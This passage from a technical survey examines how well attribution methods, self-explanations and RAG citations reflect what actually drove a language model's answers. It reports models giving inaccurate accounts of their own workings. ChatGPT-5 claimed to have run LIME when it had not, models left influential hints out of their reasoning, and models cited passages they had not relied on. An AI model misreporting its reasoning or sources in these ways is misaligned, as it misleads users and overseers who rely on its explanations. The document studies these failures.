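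This avoids an arbitrary baseline but doesn't solve the problem with redundant words. If A is equally likely to be present or absent when B is present, A's score is ln(1/0.5), or 0.69, for AND and ln(1/1), or 0, for OR.

Averaging over possible replacements can also hide a word's effect when other words act as proxies for it. Suppose a model refuses a loan with probability 0.8 if the application contains "female" and 0.2 if it contains "male" in the same place. If the other words make both options equally likely, the average probability of refusal is 0.5 and the score for "female" is ln(0.8/0.5), or 0.47. If the application also mentions maternity leave, "female" may have a weight of 0.95, which raises the average to 0.77 and lowers the score to 0.04. Changing "female" to "male" would still cut the probability of refusal from 0.8 to 0.2, and leave-one-out with "male" as the replacement would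 show this.

In experiments that fit this reasoning, Shilpika and colleagues found that the rest of the prompt implied most tokens with scores near zero. Exceptions were more common in the older models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. A low score can therefore mean that the model could have guessed the word, rather than that the word had no influence.

Negative scores were useful for repairing prompts. A small Llama model gave a garbled reply to a prompt that labelled a text about the Cassini space probe "Passage" and then asked when the probe was launched. The tokenizer splits "Passage" into "Pass" and "age", and "age" had a negative score, which means the reply would have been more likely on average with other tokens there. The model ranked "entence", apparently from "Sentence", above "age". Changing the label to "Sentence" made the answer more coherent, though oddly "Passentence" worked just as well.

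Shilpika and colleagues also replaced each token with its most plausible alternatives and counted how often the model gave exactly the same response. The model repeated its original response less often when the replaced token had a high score. This supports the weak claim for this kind of edit, but the result is partly expected because the scores are computed by averaging over such replacements.

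On six models, they compared their method with five others: two gradient-based methods, LIME, leave-one-out (which they call occlusion), and ReAgent, which also replaces tokens with plausible alternatives. The four measures were comprehensiveness, sufficiency, a deletion curve, and infidelity, the average squared error when the scores are used to predict the effects of random changes. They report that their method was better than the others or "within a close range" in most cases. That wording would also cover cases where their method did slightly worse, and seven prompts are too few to rank the methods. The deletion test also replaced tokens, which may have favoured methods that work by replacement.

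Regardless of these results, the method has the advantage of having no settings to tune, whereas ReAgent's scores, for example, depend on how many replacements it tries. But it must run the model once for every token in the vocabulary at every position in the prompt. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so a 20-token prompt takes about a million runs. Shilpika and colleagues suggest that considering only the most probable replacements would reduce the computation, but they have not yet tested this.

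## Important words named by the chat model itself

If a user asks which words in the question about warfarin and ibuprofen mattered most, the system might name the two drugs. A highlight on those words would look the same as one produced by a removal method.

The chat software gives the model the whole conversation, including the model's earlier "No" and the new question, and the model writes the list like any other reply. Nobody removes a word or computes a gradient. If the list includes scores, such as 0.9 for "warfarin", the model wrote those as text too. Self-explanations therefore take very little computation and work with any chat model, including closed ones. But the list is only a prediction about which words had an effect, and it can be wrong.

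### Can a second run explain the first?

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that such replies are not explanations at all:

1. A model produces an output.
2. When a user asks for an explanation, the model runs again and produces more text.
3. A real explanation of the output would have to draw on what produced it, such as the training data, the model's parameters or its activations (the numbers it computed along the way).
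4. If the model has no access to this information while it writes the explanation, the explanation can't reflect it.

According to Sarkar, asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt makes no difference. He calls the explanations "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they are supposed to describe, and he worries about the false confidence they create. In one well-known example, New York lawyers filed a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had made up. They had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that they were real.

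The weak point in the argument is the "if" in step 4. In a chat model, each token's vectors depend only on that token and earlier ones, so adding the new question doesn't change the vectors for "warfarin" or for the position where the model chose "No". Attention can draw on those vectors while the model writes its list, so the second run has access to some of the activations from the first. The model may not use them when it names important words, and experiments are needed to find out. In a new conversation, with different text before the question, the vectors would be different.

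A list of important words can also be right without access to the model's internals. Sarkar counts LIME as a genuine explanation, although it only compares the model's inputs with its outputs. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, suggest two ways a self-explanation could match the model's behaviour. The model might be able to simulate what it would do with a different input, because the same parameters produce both the answer and the explanation. Or it might imitate people well enough at both tasks for the answer and the explanation to agree. For example, a model that answers as a pharmacist would, and names the words a pharmacist would name, could often be right by accident about which words affected its answer.

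Sarkar's argument shows that nothing in the procedure of asking a chat model to name its important words guarantees a correct list. LIME calculates its scores from measured model outputs, whereas someone has to check a self-explanation against such measurements afterwards.

### Early tests on ChatGPT and open models

In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to label 100 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, state its confidence in each label between 0 and 1, and give every word an importance score between −1 and 1. They requested the scores before the label in one prompt and after it in another. For comparison, they computed scores with leave-one-out and LIME.

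| Prompt | Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Label flips when the top word is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores first | Leave-one-out | 0.15 | 0.26 | 18% |
| Scores first | LIME | 0.17 | 0.22 | 13% |
| Scores first | ChatGPT's own scores | 0.19 | 0.25 | 16% |
| Label first | Leave-one-out | 0.20 | 0.23 | 14% |
| Label first | LIME | 0.27 | 0.20 | 10% |
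| Label first | ChatGPT's own scores | 0.27 | 0.22 | 7% |

ChatGPT's scores did about as well as LIME's, which took an average of 183 altered sentences and about 20 minutes per explanation. In a separate test, Huang and colleagues asked ChatGPT only for a few important words, which is closer to what a user would do. Removing all of these words changed the label in 34 percent of sentences in one order and 31 percent in the other, compared with 40 and 31 percent for LIME's top words.

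A tie with LIME means little here because the measurements were coarse. ChatGPT's probabilities weren't available, so Huang and colleagues used the confidence it stated in its reply, usually a round number that hardly changed when words were removed. For "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever", the stated confidence was 0.90, and it was still 0.80 when only "One of the, movies." remained. With the scores-first prompt, removing a single word left the stated confidence unchanged for 82.6 percent of words. If most measured effects are zero, good and bad lists will get similar marks. The three methods also disagreed strongly about which words mattered, although none was clearly better than the others.

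Some details of the scores fit Sarkar's view. The sentences averaged 18.2 words, but with the scores-first prompt, ChatGPT used an average of only 2.72 different scores per sentence. When the experimenters added worked examples with less rounded numbers, ChatGPT copied some of the numbers. One example gave "great" a score of 0.825, and ChatGPT then gave "great" the same score in an unrelated sentence, where the copied number did not measure the word's effect.

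Asking ChatGPT for scores also made its labels less accurate. It got 92 percent of them right when it didn't have to explain anything, 88 percent when the scores came after the label, and 85 percent when they came before it. In the last case, the model reads the scores when it chooses the label, so they may have influenced the choice.

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy avoided confidence numbers altogether. They tested word lists as follows:

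1. The model classifies a text. "Unknown" is one of the possible answers.
2. In a new conversation, the model lists the words without which nobody could determine the answer.
3. The experimenters replace those words with the marker "REDACTED".
4. In another new conversation, the model classifies the redacted text. If it answers "unknown", the list counts as faithful.

The models also had to redact the text themselves and write counterfactuals, which are edited versions of the text meant to get the opposite answer. The experiments covered five Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The four datasets, with 277 to 25,000 test examples each, consisted of film reviews, two sets of multiple-choice questions about short texts, and pairs of passages where the model had to decide whether one followed from the other.

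No kind of self-explanation was reliable across models and tasks. On film reviews, counterfactuals were the most faithful for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral and redactions for Falcon 40B. The largest Llama 2 model's word lists were faithful for the pairs of passages and the simpler multiple-choice set, but not for film reviews. Rewording the prompts made little difference to how faithful the explanations were.

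As with other deletion tests, redundant words can make a good list fail. The test can also be too easy. Almost any careful model would answer "unknown" to "My father takes REDACTED. Can he take REDACTED for a sore knee?", because no one can answer without the drug names. The list would pass even if the model had chosen it purely from general medical knowledge.

### Newer models against removal methods

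Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, tested more recent models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B. The models had to decide whether two database records describe the same thing. For example, one record might describe a Nikon D850 camera and the other a Nikon D750. Along with its answer, each model scored either every word or every field, such as the model name or the type of sensor. The study used ten datasets, three of them newly made so that the models could not have seen them in training.

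To test the scores, the experimenters drew deletion curves by removing between 10 and 90 percent of the words or fields and measuring how well the model still did the task. A smaller area under the curve is better. The self-explanations had areas between 0.13 and 0.32. Two removal methods designed for this task stayed below 0.1 for all three models: LEMON, a variant of LIME, and CERTA, which copies values from other records into one of the two being compared until the answer flips. The average gap was smallest for ChatGPT-5's word scores after step-by-step reasoning (0.048 behind LEMON) and largest for Llama's word scores with a plain prompt (0.247 behind CERTA).

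A deletion test favours methods that work by deletion, which may account for part of the gap. But the self-explanations also did badly on checks that involve no deletion. Teofili and colleagues used three prompts: a plain one, one asking for step-by-step reasoning, and one with ten worked examples. The rank correlation of the field rankings across prompts was often between 0 and 0.5 for Claude and Llama, and averaged about 0.6 for ChatGPT-5. Some of this disagreement could reflect real differences in how the model decides, since Huang and colleagues point out that changing a model's prompt effectively makes it a different model.

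That explanation doesn't account for contradictions under the same prompt. Each model also had to change the records so that its own answer would flip. For every model and prompt, on average no more than 5 percent of the words changed were among those the model had just scored highest, which are the words it would be expected to change.

They also asked the models how they had calculated their scores, in 20 conversations per model. ChatGPT-5 usually replied that it had run LIME, and quoted LIME's formula for weighting altered copies of a text. It had not run LIME, because the scores had come in a single reply. In several conversations, ChatGPT-5 described its numbers as "illustrative placeholders". Llama named various methods, including word similarity and alphabetical distance. Claude described a rule of thumb that gives positive scores to fields that differ between the records, based on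 how informative such fields usually are, and added that it had not really run LIME.

Claude's account of its method was the most believable, but ChatGPT-5's scores were the most faithful of the three. So a believable account is a poor guide to whether the scores are faithful. With the plain prompt, Claude's scores were less faithful when its answer was wrong than when it was right, by 0.47 on the same scale. Worked examples reduced the difference to 0.09. The other two models and the removal methods showed almost no such difference.

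Teofili and colleagues combined removal methods with self-explanations to reduce the computation needed. Their method, ELLMER, collects the top-scored words from all three prompts, starts with the five that appear most often, and runs a removal method on only those. If their scores add up to too little, it adds more words. The results were nearly as faithful as those of the full removal methods and, according to the paper's summary, required up to ten times less computation.

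ELLMER's success is also evidence in favour of self-explanations, because a search restricted to the models' lists would have failed if those lists had regularly missed the words that mattered. The models seem reasonably good at finding candidate words but bad at ranking them. For the father's question, one could ask the model for important words and then replace each one to see what happens, which would take a few runs.

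In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to estimate the chance that a borrower would repay, and calculated SHAP scores for 250 loans, using about 440 runs each. They report that the models' self-explanations often failed to match these scores. But the prompt about individual features, such as annual income or interest rate, gave only the feature's name and asked whether it would affect "the application" positively, negatively or not at all, without including an application. The reply could only express a general opinion about lending, so a mismatch with SHAP doesn't show that the model misreported why it had rated a particular borrower as risky.

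### Rewriting the text to change the answer

A counterfactual can give a user more information than a list of words, because it also shows what to replace them with. It is also easy to check by giving the model its own edited text and seeing whether the answer changes.

The check can pass an uninformative explanation, as in an example from Madsen, Chandar and Reddy. Llama 2 was asked to turn a negative review of a film about the outlaw Ned Kelly into a positive one with as few edits as possible. It rewrote nearly everything, and the new review called the film a "must-see". The model then classified the new review as positive, so the explanation counted as faithful, even though it doesn't show which words in the original led the model to classify it as negative.

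Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models on film reviews and on pairs of sentences where the model judges whether one follows from the other. They measured how close the edited text stayed to the original and what share of the edits fell on words people had marked as evidence for the correct answer.

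Larger models were much better at changing their own answers. On film reviews, the success rate rose from 4 percent for the smallest Llama model (1 billion parameters) to 89 percent for the largest (70 billion), and from 12 to 87 percent for Qwen. Across all settings, each doubling in size went with an increase of about 12 percentage points. The larger models' edits also fell more often on the words people had marked.

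Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at locating the evidence behind their own predictions. Their results fit this conclusion, but they also fit the simpler explanation that larger models write and classify better. In an example from their prompts, the model turns "dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" into "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". Any competent writer could make this edit, and almost any competent classifier would change its answer. The success rate would therefore rise with size even if larger models had no special access to the causes of their own predictions. The study doesn't test whether a model's own edits change its answers more often than edits written by another model of similar ability, a comparison needed to separate the two explanations.

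The experiment with different prompts is more directly relevant to highlights. One prompt asked for an edited text that would get the opposite label. A second made the same request in the conversation where the model had given its answer. The third, called rationale-guided, first asked the model to list the words that had caused its answer, then to change as few of those words as necessary and no others.

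For Qwen 32B on film reviews, the rationale-guided edits looked best but worked worst:

| Prompt | Answer changed | Closeness to the original text | Edits on words people had marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 92% | 0.74 | 43% |
| Same conversation | 94% | 0.83 | 48% |
| Rationale-guided | 82% | 0.90 | 60% |

Someone judging the explanations by eye would have preferred the rationale-guided ones, because they were short and focused on the words a person would choose. Kalyvas and colleagues suspect that these edits reflect the structure of the prompt more than the model's reasons.

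The pattern was less clear across all 20 combinations of model and dataset. The rationale-guided prompt did worse than the same-conversation prompt in 13 of them but better than the plain prompt in 11. Its average success rate was 63 percent, compared with 62 percent for the plain prompt and 65 percent for the same-conversation prompt. The models that did worse with it were mainly those with at least 14 billion parameters. Success rates may also be lower because a model that can change only a few listed words has less room to change its answer, even if it has listed the right ones. Qwen 32B's 82 percent success rate under that restriction is quite good and suggests that its lists usually contained words with a real effect.

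The same-conversation prompt beat the plain one in 16 of the 20 combinations. This is consistent with the model drawing on its vectors from the first run, but the average gain was small and the fuller conversation may have helped in other ways.

### Hints that go unmentioned

Hint experiments apply the planted-cue test to self-explanations. The experimenter asks the model a question, asks it again with a hint such as "I think the answer is (A)", and picks out the cases where the hint changed the answer. An honest explanation of the new answer should mention the hint.

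*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025) summarizes two well-known experiments of this kind, one by Miles Turpin and others in 2023 and one by Yanda Chen and others in 2025. In both, the reasoning that models wrote before answering often left out the hint. The 2025 experiment included reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Doi and colleagues report that these did better than other models but still had room for improvement. The chat models given the planted suggestion "the author is in the wrong" in 2026 also seldom acknowledged it.

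This result is a problem for anyone who relies on a list of important words, because users often include such hints. If the user had added "I'm sure it's fine, but" to the question about ibuprofen, and the answer had changed from "No" to "Yes" as a result, those added words would be the most useful ones to highlight. A model that named "warfarin" and "ibuprofen" instead would give a plausible list that omits the reason for the dangerous answer.

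An omission in written reasoning is hard to interpret, though, because the model might be able to report the hint's influence even if it didn't write it down. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly by adding hints such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and asking the model Qwen3-8B what would happen to its answer if the hint were removed. They designed the prompts so that the hint would change the answer in roughly half the cases, but Qwen predicted a change only 8.6 percent of the time. When removing the hint did change the answer, Qwen named the correct new answer only 10.3 percent of the time.

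Qwen failed even when the question referred directly to the hint. Li and colleagues see this as consistent with a 2025 experiment by Chen and others, which they say found that no model would ever report using a hint. "Ever" is too strong, since reasoning models did better than others in that experiment. But brevity or tact can't explain Qwen's failure, because it was asked for a prediction and gave a wrong one.

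### Training models on measured effects

A model learns to write explanations largely from text by people, who have no knowledge of its inner workings. It is not surprising that its lists resemble what a person would say. Doi and colleagues tried to change this by training models on the results of a removal method:

1. They measured the leave-one-out effect of each word in a text, with a redaction marker as the baseline.
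2. They took the word with the largest effect as the correct explanation.
3. They trained the model to name that word when asked for the most important one, using 50,000 such examples mixed with 10,000 examples of ordinary instructions.
4. They tested the trained model on new texts by redacting the word it named and checking whether its answer changed.

Other copies of the model were trained to redact the word or replace it with one that suggests a different answer. The models were the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Tulu 2, which is based on Llama 2. The texts were tweets (positive or negative), pairs of sentences (whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither) and news headlines (four topics). The table shows how often the 13-billion-parameter model's answer changed, before and after training.

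| Kind of self-explanation | Tweets | Sentence pairs | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name one word | 14% → 26% | 18% → 30% | 19% → 28% |
| Redact one word | 11% → 20% | 32% → 31% | 15% → 27% |
| Replace one word | 30% → 60% | 24% → 19% | 5% → 42% |

Training with explanations improved the scores in 15 of the 18 combinations across the two models. Training on the correct labels alone usually improved the scores little or made them worse. The gains therefore came from the explanations and not from greater familiarity with the tasks.

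A score of 26 percent is better than it looks, because no single word can change the answer to most of these texts. In a sample of tweets from the training data, redacting the word with the largest measured effect changed the 13-billion model's answer only 30 percent of the time, and the 7-billion model's 34 percent of the time. After training, redacting the words the models themselves named changed their answers 26 and 30 percent of the time, up from 14 and 12 percent. Training therefore closed most of the gap between the self-explanations and the removal method.

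Some results suggest that the models learned more than a vocabulary of emotional words. A 13-billion-parameter model trained to name words in tweets also improved by 7 percentage points on sentence pairs and 4 on headlines. Its successful explanations often named words like "not", "hate" and "love" in tweets, but words like "Iraq", "Google" and "Stocks" in headlines. With no limit on how many words it could name for a tweet, it scored 44 percent, up from 23 percent before training. Training on one kind of explanation also helped with others. For example, a model trained to name words got better at redacting and replacing them. However, models trained to redact or replace words had trouble doing so on tasks they had not seen in training.

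Li and colleagues trained models to predict the effects of hints, and one of their comparisons bears directly on Sarkar's argument. If a self-explanation is only an educated guess from the outside, another model should be able to learn to make the same guess. They trained a copy of Qwen3-8B and a copy of Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether removing the hint would change the original Qwen's answer, and if so, to what.

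| Model predicting Qwen's behaviour | Whole prediction correct | Changed or unchanged (F1) | New answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | 8.9 | 44.4 | 35.3 |
| Llama, trained | 58.1 | 70.5 | 71.6 |
| Qwen, trained | 83.4 | 87.0 | 90.6 |

All scores are out of 100, and F1 here measures accuracy with equal weight on changed and unchanged answers. The rise from 8.9 to 83.4 in the first column probably exaggerates the effect of training, because that column requires an exact match with the reference text, and an untrained model may fail on the wording alone. The rise in F1 from 44.4 to 87.0 is a fairer measure and still a large improvement.

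The trained Qwen's lead over the trained Llama is good evidence that a model can have an advantage in predicting itself, which Li and colleagues call privileged access. A model could have this advantage without introspection. A copy of Qwen can predict what Qwen would answer without the hint by ignoring the hint and answering the question, whereas Llama has to learn where Qwen's answers differ from its own. Such simulation would be enough to support the weak claim that a word changed the answer, and Sarkar's argument gives no reason to expect it to fail.

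Other experiments in the paper tested interventions on possible mediators, not just on words. In one, the experimenters replaced some of Qwen's internal vectors during a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of" with those from a parallel sentence about Rome, and the trained models had to predict how this would affect the next word. The trained copy of Qwen got the whole prediction right 64 percent of the time, Llama 54 percent and the untrained Qwen 5 percent.

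In another experiment, models described what kinds of text activate certain directions in Llama 3.1 8B's internal vectors. A trained copy of that model scored 76 out of 100 for agreement with reference descriptions, slightly above a Llama model almost nine times as large, which reached 74 at best. But Llama 3 8B, an earlier model from the same family, did as well, with 77. Having similar internal vectors seems to matter more than being the same model.

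Both training methods need many measured effects, and these describe one version of a model. Doi and colleagues trained the model whose answers they wanted to explain, which changed its answers too. The 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy on tweets rose from 71 to 79 percent after it learned to name words. Li and colleagues left the original Qwen unchanged and trained a copy to explain it. In a chat product built that way, one model would write the "No" and a slightly different one would name "warfarin". Li and colleagues advise checking such explanations against direct experiments whenever the stakes are high. For the father's question, that would mean replacing "warfarin" and asking again.

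## Citations and highlighted source passages

A chat system that answers from documents can highlight part of a source instead of words in the question. Suppose the user uploads the leaflet that came with the father's warfarin, and the system answers, "No, ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding [2]." Clicking "[2]" opens the leaflet with one sentence highlighted. The model may have taken its answer from that sentence or from its training.

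### How a passage gets its mark

In many systems, the software puts numbered passages into the prompt, and the model itself writes citation markers such as "[2]" along with its answer. The model generates these markers like any other text, so the citation is a self-explanation and can be wrong in the same ways as a list of important words.

Other systems add citations after the model finishes its answer, using a separate step that looks for passages matching each statement. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call such citations unfaithful by design, because the matching step uses no information about how the model produced the answer. If the system searches for sources only after the model has answered, the passage wasn't in the model's input and can't have influenced the answer.

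A developer can also remove passages and measure how the answer's probability changes. Only this approach tests whether a passage influenced the answer, because finding a matching passage afterwards shows only that the two agree.

### Correct and faithful citations

Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the cited passage supports the statement, and faithful if the passage also had a causal effect on the statement. In their example, a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a document containing that sentence. The user sees the same text whether or not the model took the answer from the document, but the citation is faithful only if it did. If the model already had the answer and then found a document that agreed, the citation is correct but unfaithful, which they call post-rationalization.

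A passage can also affect the answer without supporting it. If the leaflet recommends paracetamol instead of ibuprofen, but the model misreads this and recommends ibuprofen, a search for supporting passages may find nothing. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) point out in *ContextCite* that a method that looks for causes would find the misread sentence, which would help the user spot the mistake. A citation of that sentence would still not be faithful by Wallat and colleagues' definition, which requires support as well as an effect.

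A correct citation is enough for a user who only wants to know whether ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin. Faithfulness, meaning that the model based its answer on the cited passage, matters when a document might differ from general knowledge, such as a contract with an unusual notice period. A model that answers from memory and then looks for support may give the usual notice period even when the contract states a different one.

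### Planting words in the wrong passage

Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalization in Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give answers with citations:

1. The model answered real search questions from five Wikipedia passages per question.
2. The experimenters took a short cited phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different passage.
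3. The model answered the question again with the altered passage in the prompt.
4. The experimenters checked whether it now cited the altered passage for that phrase.

When the phrase was in a randomly chosen document, the model cited that document 12 percent of the time (116 of 936 cases). The rate was 57 percent for passages the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55 percent for passages it had cited for something else. A stray phrase at the end of a passage supports nothing, so these citations suggest that the model was matching words.

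The paper's abstract is too strong in claiming that up to 57 percent of citations lack faithfulness. That figure is for passages altered to attract a citation, so it is weak evidence of how often ordinary citations are unfaithful. The test also doesn't show that the answers came from memory, because the model could have read the answer in the right passage and then cited the wrong one.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and added a control without the planted words. Planting four words in an uncited passage moved the citation for 14.0, 9.1 and 14.8 percent of statements on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and for 2.9 percent on a set based on web pages. In one case, the model named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger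 plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary.

The control made the biggest difference for passages that the answer already cited for another statement. When any citation of the altered passage counted, the rate was 79 to 90 percent with the planted words. Without them it was 100 percent, because the experimenters had picked passages that the answer already cited. Wallat and colleagues' 55 percent is for such passages. They say they looked only at citations for the planted phrase, which should avoid the problem, but they had no control to confirm it.

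Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model may have cited the altered passage because it was following their prompt, if clumsily: the prompt told it to use only the numbered passages, and the altered passage did contain the words of the answer. They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers. None did detectably better, and one did slightly worse.

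Evidence from inside a model also suggests that citing can be separate from answering. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B simple questions, such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", with either a relevant or an irrelevant document. They copied internal vectors from one run into the other and measured how this affected whether the model started a citation. A match between "Uganda" in the document and "Uganda" in the question had a strong influence, while the vectors at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the most influential. A citation based on matching names would look just as convincing to a user as one based on the answer. The experiment covers only one model and very simple questions.

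### Changing the facts in the passages

A more direct test of whether an answer came from the passages is to change the passages. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and repeated the question. The model had used the passages if it gave the false number, and had answered from memory if it gave the original.

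Qwen2.5-7B followed the altered passages when it dated the first iPhone's release to 1967. But it dated the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1037, from memory, and cited two passages that had been altered to give 1866. The share of answers from memory rose from 1.2 percent for the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) to 13.3 percent for the largest tested (14 billion), and was 15.7 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. In the four larger models, between 89 and 100 percent of the answers from memory included a citation, about the same as for answers from the passages.

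These rates depend heavily on the details of the test. In an earlier version, the experimenters left the passages' titles unchanged, so a model could read the true year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Correcting this lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7 to 8.2 percent. The same model's rate also depended on how far off the false year was, at 4.6 percent for 2 to 5 years and 16.3 percent for 120 to 200 years. Rejecting an absurd date is sensible, but the test counts it as answering from memory.

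Abbas and colleagues also tested whether software that judges if a passage supports a statement could identify the answers a model gave from memory. It did no better than chance. They explain that a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer, which would defeat even a perfect checker in ordinary use. However, their result doesn't demonstrate this, because the altered passages no longer contained the numbers in these answers and a good checker should have detected the mismatch.

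### Scoring passages by removing them

ContextCite applies LIME's approach to the sentences of a document. It makes copies with random selections of sentences missing, where every selection is equally likely, and computes the probability *p* of the original answer for each copy. It then fits this formula:

ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] ≈ *b* + Σ wᵢvᵢ

Here vᵢ is 1 if sentence *i* is present and 0 if it is missing, wᵢ is the sentence's weight, used as its score, and *b* is a constant. The left side can take any value, which suits a linear formula better than a probability between 0 and 1. If a sentence has a weight of 2, for example, removing it should lower the probability of the answer from 88 to 50 percent.

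In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues explained an answer about the weather in Antarctica using 32 copies of a 98-sentence text. The formula then has 99 unknown numbers and only 32 measurements, which is normally too few to solve it. ContextCite handles this with lasso, a method that penalizes large weights and sets most of them to zero. This works when only a few sentences matter. In the Antarctica example two did, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of their separate effects.

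ContextCite can also explain a single statement by using the probability of that statement with the earlier part of the answer held fixed. Cohen-Wang and colleagues test the scores by removing new random sets of source sentences and computing the rank correlation between the predicted and measured effects. This directly tests the weak claim at the sentence level.

A highlighted sentence may still be too long to show which detail mattered. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) introduces MExGen, which extends LIME and SHAP to long documents. MExGen first scores passages or sentences, then divides the highest-scoring ones into phrases and scores those. For a document of 100 sentences with eight phrases each, removing every phrase in turn takes 800 runs, while removing each sentence and then each phrase in the top three sentences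 takes 124. Like PIZZA's search, this shortcut can miss a fact that appears twice.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested MExGen on summaries and question answering, using automated and human evaluations. They found that it could give more faithful explanations than the available alternatives, including the models' self-explanations.

*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) scores single tokens without running the chat model on altered documents. It stores each document token with a vector representing the text before it. To explain a token in the answer, it finds the places in the document where the preceding text is most similar and uses the tokens stored there to predict the answer token. A document token's score is its Shapley value in this prediction, meaning its average contribution to getting the answer token right.

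With Llama 3, TokenShapley chose the passage that people had marked as the source for 92.5 percent of the examples in one dataset, compared with 83.9 percent for a method that compares the model's internal vectors. On news summaries, though, removing TokenShapley's top sentences lowered the log-probability of the summary by 1.01, compared with 1.38 for ContextCite with 64 copies. That test favours ContextCite because it is built to predict such drops.

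More fundamentally, a document token can get a positive score only if it is identical to the token in the answer. If the word "No" doesn't appear in the warfarin leaflet, nothing in the leaflet can get a positive score for the "No" in the answer. The method therefore suits names and numbers copied from a document, and its scores describe the vote rather than the chat model.

### Searching for a passage that is enough

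BLIP, a system by Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, searches for a small part of the text that reproduces the answer on its own. One use is a database of police records, where journalists need to check which officers a model has named from files dozens of pages long. BLIP turns the idea behind the sufficiency measure into a search with two phases:

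1. It divides the text into 20 blocks and ranks them by relevance to the question and answer. In the simplest version, it adds blocks in that order until the model, given only those blocks, repeats its answer.
2. It deletes sentences from the result, one at a time or in growing batches, as long as the answer stays the same. It stops when removing any remaining sentence would change the answer.

Lin and colleagues tested BLIP on seven datasets, five of which each contain 500 questions about ordinary text. The last column of the table shows how often GPT-4o gave the same answer from the sentences it had cited as its sources.

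| Dataset | Kind of text | Share of the text BLIP kept | GPT-4o's own choice was enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qasper | scientific papers | 3.3% | 65% |
| NL_DEV | Wikipedia | 4.6% | 77% |
| HotpotQA | Wikipedia, mostly multi-step questions | 7.9% | 79% |
| CUAD | legal contracts | 2.8% | 71% |
| PubMedQA | medical research | about 12% | 76% |

BLIP's passages always reproduced the answer because the search accepts only passages that do. The search used 1.1 to 1.4 times as much compute as answering the original question and took 4 to 10 seconds, which is little for a method that runs the model repeatedly.

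The other two datasets, with 100 questions each about tables of films and restaurants, are a better test because the correct rows are known. BLIP's selection always included the correct rows, and it included no others for 96 to 100 percent of the questions. GPT-4o named exactly the correct rows for 62 to 79 percent.

A passage that reproduces the answer may still explain it poorly. Lin and colleagues give the example of averaging the numbers 1 to 5. The number 3 alone has the same average, so BLIP could return only that number. In another example, the question is when a paper was published, and BLIP finds a reference list entry for a different paper from the same year.

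Knowledge from training causes a similar problem. If the model would answer "No" to the question about ibuprofen without any leaflet, BLIP could delete every relevant sentence and still get the same answer. Yes-or-no questions, which make up 71 percent of the CUAD set, are also easier to answer correctly by luck. Asking the question once with no document would be a useful control.

### When several passages would do

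Suppose a contract gives its start date as 1 March on page 1 and again on page 9. A model asked for the date could take it from either page. BLIP tests each passage in isolation, where the model has nowhere else to find the date, so both sentences pass. If both remain after the first phase, BLIP tries to delete the later one first, so it keeps page 1 even if the model had used page 9. BLIP can also search for several sufficient passages, which would show the user that the date appears twice, but not which sentence the model relied on.

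Removing passages doesn't establish which one the model used either. Suppose the probability of "1 March" is 0.95 when the context includes the sentence on page 1, the one on page 9, or both, and 0.10 when it includes neither. Leave-one-out gives both sentences a score of zero. ContextCite's formula, ignoring the lasso penalty, gives each a weight of about 2.6. These weights correctly show that both sentences can support the answer, but wrongly predict a large drop from removing just one. The numbers would be the same whether the model normally reads page 1 and falls back on page 9 or does the reverse.

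A model can also answer from memory. For 220 of the statements that Abbas and colleagues tested, Qwen2.5-7B could give the right number without any passages. When the passages contained a false number, it gave that number in 191 of these cases. Removing the passages would have made them look unnecessary, because the model would still have answered correctly, yet a false number in them usually changed the answer. This may help explain why, in the same study, ContextCite's scores did no better than chance at telling whether an answer came from memory or from the passages.

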